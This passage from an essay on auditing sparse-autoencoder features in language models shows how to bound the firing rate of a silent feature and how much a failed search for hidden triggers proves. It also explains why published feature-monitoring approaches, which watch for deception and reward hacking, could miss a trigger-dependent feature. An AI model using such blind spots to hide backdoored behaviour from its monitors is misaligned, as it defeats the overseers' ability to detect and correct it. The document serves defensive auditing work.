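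The same approach also bounds the probability of no failures in future use. With $t = 0.9$ and 10,000 silent documents, F has at least a 97.4% chance of staying silent on the next 10,000. In the worst case, a live F fires on about 7 documents in 100,000. For a day with 100 million similar conversations, the chance of silence is at least 90.0%, and the worst-case rate is about 9 in 100 million. This rate is the worst case because a higher one would be more likely to show up in the audit, and a lower one would be less likely to show up that day. The auditor has to redo the calculation for each claim instead of reusing one "conservative" prior.

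### What the failed search adds

Suppose the auditor gave a 1% prior probability to F being trigger-dependent and treated the other 99% as features that can't fire. If the search finds 95% of trigger-dependent features, its failure leaves

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99} \approx 0.05\%$$

This looks like a twentyfold reduction in risk, but it depends on the untested assumption that the search finds hidden triggers as reliably as it found the 60 calibration features.

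It helps to separate three possibilities. Say the auditor's prior is 90% that F is dead, 9% that it is a rare natural feature and 1% that it is trigger-dependent:

| | Before the search | After failure, if it finds 95% of both kinds | After failure, if it finds 95% of natural features and no triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 90% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Rare natural feature | 9% | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| Trigger-dependent | 1% | 0.055% | 1.09% |

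In the last column, the probability of a trigger rises slightly because the search has ruled out most of the alternatives. If F can fire at all, it is now more likely than not to depend on a trigger.

It would also be a mistake to put the 99.4% into the earlier formula as a new $t$ and claim 99.4% confidence in a limit of one in a million. A natural feature that fires on one document in 10 million is likely to be silent in the audit and may also be harder for the search to find than the calibration features were. The two results can share a cause, so I would report them separately and leave the combined probability out of the main claim.

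### What published audits do

Published audits mostly start from features that fired. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, Der, Kamath and Thompson write that in their work at Anthropic they typically find transcripts with concerning behavior and then investigate the important features active in them. This is a sensible way to explain known behavior, but it can't find F.

*AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviors, gives its auditing agent a tool for reading SAE features. The tool runs 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discards features it considers low-level or syntactic, along with whole positions where the active features don't form a coherent group, so a feature can fire and still be missing from the results. Even if a feature never fired on 50 independent prompts, that would only support an upper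 bound of 5.8% on the share of prompts that activate it.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model and compared an early version with the final one. Researchers ranked features by how much their average activation changed on several sets of prompts. A feature that was silent in both versions has a change of zero, so it can't reach the top of such a ranking. Most features got automatic labels, and one labeled "Word fragments and partial tokens" came third on one set of tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The card doesn't discuss that feature further, although an auditor can learn little about what it does from such a vague label.

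The ranking turned up no features related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic calls the experiments "far from airtight" and says that "absence of evidence does not conclusively rule this hypothesis out". This caution is appropriate, but without a count of independent prompts and a threshold, a reader can't turn the null result into an upper bound on how often such features activate.

Anthropic monitored features while training Claude Mythos Preview. The team chose features for a list of concepts, including deception and reward hacking, and added others they had noticed in transcripts. They flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. F has no known concept, so it wouldn't be chosen for one, but an operator could easily add it. A feature that was always zero in calibration doesn't need a percentile threshold, because any activation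 would be worth recording.

The same system card has a good example of an informative zero count, though for a behavior instead of a feature. Researchers told the model to take a particular action 1% of the time. Without a source of randomness or a hint, it took the action in none of 4,000 samples. A model following the instruction would have taken it about 40 times, so the result practically rules out a 1% rate. The upper bound on the rate is 7.5 in 10,000, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 is still possible.

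### How to word the result

The auditor could defend this sentence:

We selected F using one sample, then tested it on another 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, drawn independently from the named corpus snapshot. Its activation never exceeded zero, so with 95% confidence it fires on at most 3 in 10,000 documents from that source.

The failed search belongs in a separate sentence, with the number of calibration features and how the auditor chose them. These three claims would be indefensible:

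- "F is a dead feature." The auditor showed that F was silent on 20,000 documents. The attempt to prove that it can't fire failed.
- "With 95% confidence, F will fire in at most 3 in 10,000 user conversations." The auditor sampled web documents. Users may write different texts, and some may be trying to make F fire.
- "There is only a 0.05% chance that F responds to a hidden trigger." The auditor measured the search on natural features and assumed it would do equally well on triggers. The 1% prior is also a guess.

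### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can't check the claim from the sentence alone. The auditor should hand over:

- the exact model and SAE weights, F's index in the dictionary, and the activation rule;
- the dated protocol, with the threshold, the unit, the sample size and the reason for choosing F;
- the corpus snapshot, the sampling code with its random seed, and the identifiers of all 20,000 documents, with their websites or other groupings;
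- the recording code, a list of any token positions it leaves out, and the result of the test with an artificial activation;
- F's highest pre-activation in each document;
- the search code, its settings and computing budget, and the full results for F and all 60 calibration features, including any earlier versions of the search that the auditor tried;
- every prior probability, with the evidence for it and the date on which the auditor wrote it down;
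- any departure from the protocol, especially documents that the auditor removed or added after the run began.

The reviewer should then rerun a few hundred randomly chosen documents with independently written code and compare F's pre-activations between the two runs. These values vary from document to document, so they should match only if both scripts read the right feature on the right texts. Comparing firings would be a poor test, because two broken scripts can both return all zeros.
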